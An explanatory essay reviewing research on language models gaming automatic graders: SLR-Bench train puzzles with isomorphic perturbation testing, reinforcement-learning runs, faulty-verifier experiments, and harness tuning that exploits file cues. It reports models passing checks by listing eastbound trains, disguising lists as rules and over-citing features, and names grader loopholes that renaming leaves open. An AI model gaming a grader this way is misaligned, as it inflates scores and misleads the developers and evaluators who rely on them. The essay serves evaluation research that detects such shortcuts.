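In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) randomised the grader instead of the questions. Their puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a set of logic problems about trains. The model gets a description of some trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the difference.

Many different rules can be correct, so the grader tests what an answer implies. According to *SLR* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, an answer H solves a task if

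B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

B is the description of the trains, E⁺ the eastbound examples and E⁻ the westbound ones. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Together, the answer and the description must imply that every eastbound train is eastbound, and must not imply that any westbound train is. The grader checks this by running the answer as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and counts a statement as false if the program can't derive it.

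A model can pass this grader by listing the eastbound trains. To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues check the same answer again after renaming every train and car, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. The table shows the method on a task with two trains.

| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Description | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
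| Eastbound | train0 | t1 |
| "A train with a red car is eastbound" | Passes | Passes |
| "train0 is eastbound" | Passes | Fails |

The renaming is one-to-one and doesn't change colours or other properties. An answer that mentions no train or car by name must therefore pass both checks or fail both. The model never reads the new names, so a difference between the two results can't come from a harder task. This test therefore needs no separate control for difficulty, unlike tests that use renamed code or planning problems.

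The renaming has to include the cars as well as the trains. In one task, GPT-5 wrote an apparent rule that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars. This is still a list, but it would give the right answers even if the trains were renamed, as long as the cars kept their names. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal such shortcuts. But the prompt asks for a rule, so writing the list as a rule could also be an attempt to follow the instructions.

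The next table covers the 250 hardest tasks. A shortcut is an answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming. The last column is the sum of shortcuts and genuine rules, which is the score the ordinary grader would have given.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts out of 250 | Score from the ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
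| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 7% |

With the ordinary grader, GPT-5 Nano would have come first, well ahead of GPT-5, although it found a genuine rule for only 3% of the tasks.

### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each answer. To test this, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One copy got its reward from the ordinary grader and the other from the renaming grader. The maximum reward was 10.

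In the run with the ordinary grader, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary grader's score kept rising while the renaming grader's levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points. In the run with the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each grader, but the runs were otherwise identical and the gap is large. Training against a grader that accepts lists can evidently teach a model to write them.

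Helff and colleagues also claim more broadly that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but the evidence for this is weaker. The standard OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had such training, and neither produced a shortcut in 1,000 tasks. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, produced 13. These results are consistent with the claim, but they also suggest that such training is not enough by itself to produce shortcuts.

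It is also unclear which models belong in which group. Helff and colleagues mark the GPT models' training method as presumed, because OpenAI has not published it. They class the Ministral-3 models as trained without verifiable rewards, but *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers' own report, describes training the reasoning versions with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning questions with known answers. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid programs, which also left fewer chances for a list to pass.

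The group's later results make the broad claim harder to defend. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and 30 of them have no shortcuts. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5. About 97% of the shortcuts come from OpenAI's models, including the open GPT-OSS models, and most of those come from the small ones. Helff and colleagues describe training with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to improve reasoning, so many of the models without shortcuts were probably trained this way too.

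A feature of certain training programmes, such as tasks whose graders accepted lists, would explain this pattern better. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 Mini shows no shortcuts, so their cause may since have changed. Models may also differ in how readily they extend a shortcut to new problems. In fine-tuning experiments on code, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that the GPT-OSS models did this much more readily than the Qwen 3 models.

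More reasoning does not always lead to more shortcuts either. Helff and colleagues report that shortcuts increased with reasoning effort for GPT-5 Mini, but on the leaderboard GPT-OSS 120B has 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. It also found genuine rules for 67.5% of the tasks at high effort, against 55% at medium. If a model writes a list mainly when it has failed to find a rule, some extra reasoning could help it think of the list, and further reasoning could help it find the rule instead.

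### Grader faults that renaming leaves in place

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train in enough detail to exclude every westbound train, for example "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with three green cars". This answer still lists the eastbound trains individually, as the original shortcut did, but it contains no names and would pass both checks. Catching it would require trains that the model has not seen.

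In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give an example from a different task, in which a model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by citing which of ten features mattered. Because the rules were a small program, an exact grader could calculate the true reasons. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several faulty graders and scored it with the exact one.

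One faulty grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite too many, in one case eight when three were enough. Its score from this grader reached 0.94, while its exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.87. Renaming the features would not expose the unnecessary ones, because a set of features that settles a decision still settles it under other names.

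Not every faulty grader did harm. With one that could not distinguish between certain related features, the model still had an exact score above 0.8. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models exploit a grader when it gives too much credit for something they can easily do. Listing trains is an example, since the model can read in the prompt which ones are eastbound.

### Files with telltale names

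A developer can also build a shortcut into an agent without changing the language model. The shortcut can be in the harness, the software around the model, which includes its instructions, memory and rules for searching and using tools. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic tuning, in which a coding agent reads the scores and logs of earlier runs and rewrites the harness to score higher. If a benchmark usually keeps its evidence in a certain kind of file, the new harness may make the agent look there first. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark will not reveal this shortcut, because their files follow the same pattern.

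Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 accounting tasks with twelve files each, to measure the effect. In each task, two evidence files contain the figures needed for the answer. The other ten are distractors, such as records for the wrong organisation or period. Five cues point to the evidence files: a short file name, a shallow folder, a high search rank, relevant records near the top, and a table in Markdown (a simple text format). Each cue appears on seven eighths of the evidence files and half of the distractors.

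A file with all five cues is evidence at least 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a file picked at random. A block of 32 tasks has 64 evidence files and 320 distractors. Each cue is missing from eight evidence files, so at most 40 of them lack a cue and at least 24 have all five. Only 10 distractors have all five, so the share of evidence among files with every cue is at least 24 out of 34.

A balanced version has the same questions, answers and ledger records, but no cue or combination of cues helps identify which files are evidence. The table gives accuracy on 208 tasks not used to tune any method.

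| Harness | With cues | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% |
| HarnessCompass | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Selected on the balanced version | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

CHASE is Zhu and colleagues' own method, while Meta-Harness, HarnessCompass and HarnessEvolve already existed. HarnessEvolve did best with the cues but lost almost all of its advantage without them.

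The untuned harness, which serves as a difficulty control, lost 67 points on the balanced version, so tuning to the cues cannot be the only cause of lower scores there. The language model may favour files near the top of the search results even without tuning. The balanced version is also harder for a solver that ignores the cues. An agent can open files only six times per task and gets half a file each time, so evidence far down the search results or in the second half of a file takes more of these openings to find.

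To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues compare gains over the untuned harness H₀ instead of raw scores:

lost gain = [R(H) − R(H₀)] with cues − [R(H) − R(H₀)] balanced

R is the accuracy and H is the tuned harness. For HarnessEvolve, the difference is 11.7 − 3.0, or about 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 14.9. For CHASE, it is 5.3 − 23.1, or about −17.8 points, because its gain was larger on the balanced version.

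Subtracting the scores is a little misleading, because the untuned harness fails 18% of the tasks with cues and 85% of the balanced ones, so the balanced version leaves much more room for improvement. HarnessEvolve fixed about 65% of the failures on tasks with cues and 4% of those on balanced tasks, while CHASE fixed 29% and 27%. This confirms that HarnessEvolve's improvement depended heavily on the cues, but CHASE seems to have been about equally effective on both versions, rather than much more effective on the balanced one.

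### Searching for unknown cues

On Syn-Ledger the designers knew the cues and could balance them. Designers of real benchmarks usually don't know all the cues, so CHASE looks for them during tuning. After each new harness, a second coding agent called the Challenger tries to wipe out the harness's gain. It proposes a change to how the benchmark presents its tasks, such as the layout of the files or the order of search results. A program then checks that the questions, answers, available documents and scoring are unchanged.

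If a change passes these checks, both harnesses are run on fresh tasks with and without it. A change that destroys enough of the gain is archived as a "counterfactual" version of the benchmark. From then on, a new harness may lose at most 5 points of its gain under any archived change, however well it does on the original benchmark. If no candidate qualifies, the procedure returns the untuned harness.

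The Challenger did not know the five cues in Syn-Ledger, yet CHASE outperformed the harness selected directly on the balanced version. This doesn't show that searching for cues works better than randomising known ones, because only the directly selected harness had to obey a fixed ban on certain kinds of edit, and each method had only one tuning run.

On real benchmarks the results are less convincing. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, the first tuned harness scored 8.2 points above the untuned one on 49 questions, but 5.1 points below it after a change to the search results. The Challenger's hypothesis was that the harness relied on units and notes being in their usual places around a table, but the change only altered the field names and nesting of the search output. When Zhu and colleagues also moved the units and notes, the harness's average score did not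 change. The harness was evidently sensitive to the output format, but probably not because of the suspected shortcut.

Sensitivity to a format is a fault only if the format can change in use. Zhu and colleagues accept this and would exempt any part of a tool's output that its provider guarantees.

The 5-point limit can also reject a better harness. In the next round, CHASE rejected a candidate that gained 15.3 points on the original format and 9.2 on the changed one, because the gains differed by 6.1 points. It later accepted a harness that gained 4.1 points on the original format and nothing on the changed one. These figures are rough because they come from only 49 questions, but a rule that ranked harnesses by their smallest gain under any format would have chosen the rejected candidate. On the 76 questions kept for the final test, CHASE scored 68.9%, HarnessEvolve 69.3% and the untuned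 harness 68.0%, but these differences are too small to show which is better.

The last test used a revised version of SWE-bench Pro that put tags around the issue and reversed the order of fields in the tool output. On 21 final tasks, this change cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8 and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The change's place in the archive could be too, because the change increased the tuned harness's gain by 16 points on the ten tasks used to search for changes but reduced it by 16 on the ten used to confirm it.

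### What to randomise

Shuffling the options before a model answers exposes a model that always answers A. The shuffle has to come before the answer, because an evaluator can't re-mark the letter C against a new order when the model chose it for the old one. Renaming the trains in the prompt would not expose a model that lists them, since it would list the new names. To expose that model, the evaluator has to change the grader after the model has answered.

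Changing the grader therefore works only for answers that should remain correct after the change. A general rule about trains should remain correct, but a Blocksworld plan has to name the blocks it moves, so every correct plan would fail after this kind of renaming. Some other tests could be adapted. For a school mathematics problem, the evaluator could ask for a short program that takes the numbers as inputs, then run it on new ones. A program that always returned a memorised 14 would fail, and the model would have no extra arithmetic to do if the new numbers were larger.

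| What varies | Shortcut that stops working | Shortcut that still works | Extra difficulty for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt at test time | Always answering A | Listing the trains | Possible, if the new text is harder to read |
| The grader | Listing the trains by name | Describing each train in detail | None |
| The training questions | Always answering A | Recognising the correct option by its wording | None at test time |

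Varying the questions or the grader during training can keep a model from learning a shortcut, but only if the shortcut depends on something that varies. For example, shuffling the training questions did not change the wording of the wrong options, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote. If these options have a recognisable style, a model could have learned to avoid them, which would also have raised its score on the final test, because the wrong options there came from the same source.

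A grader used in training also needs to draw new random changes for each answer. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* notes that the SLR-Bench dataset includes both the ordinary and the renaming grader, so developers can train against either. The leaderboard gives the example of renaming train0 to iso_t0. If the new names always followed that pattern, a model that listed every eastbound train under both names would pass both checks, and the gap between the two rewards would stay at zero. Drawing the names at random after each answer would prevent this, because the model could not know which new names to list.
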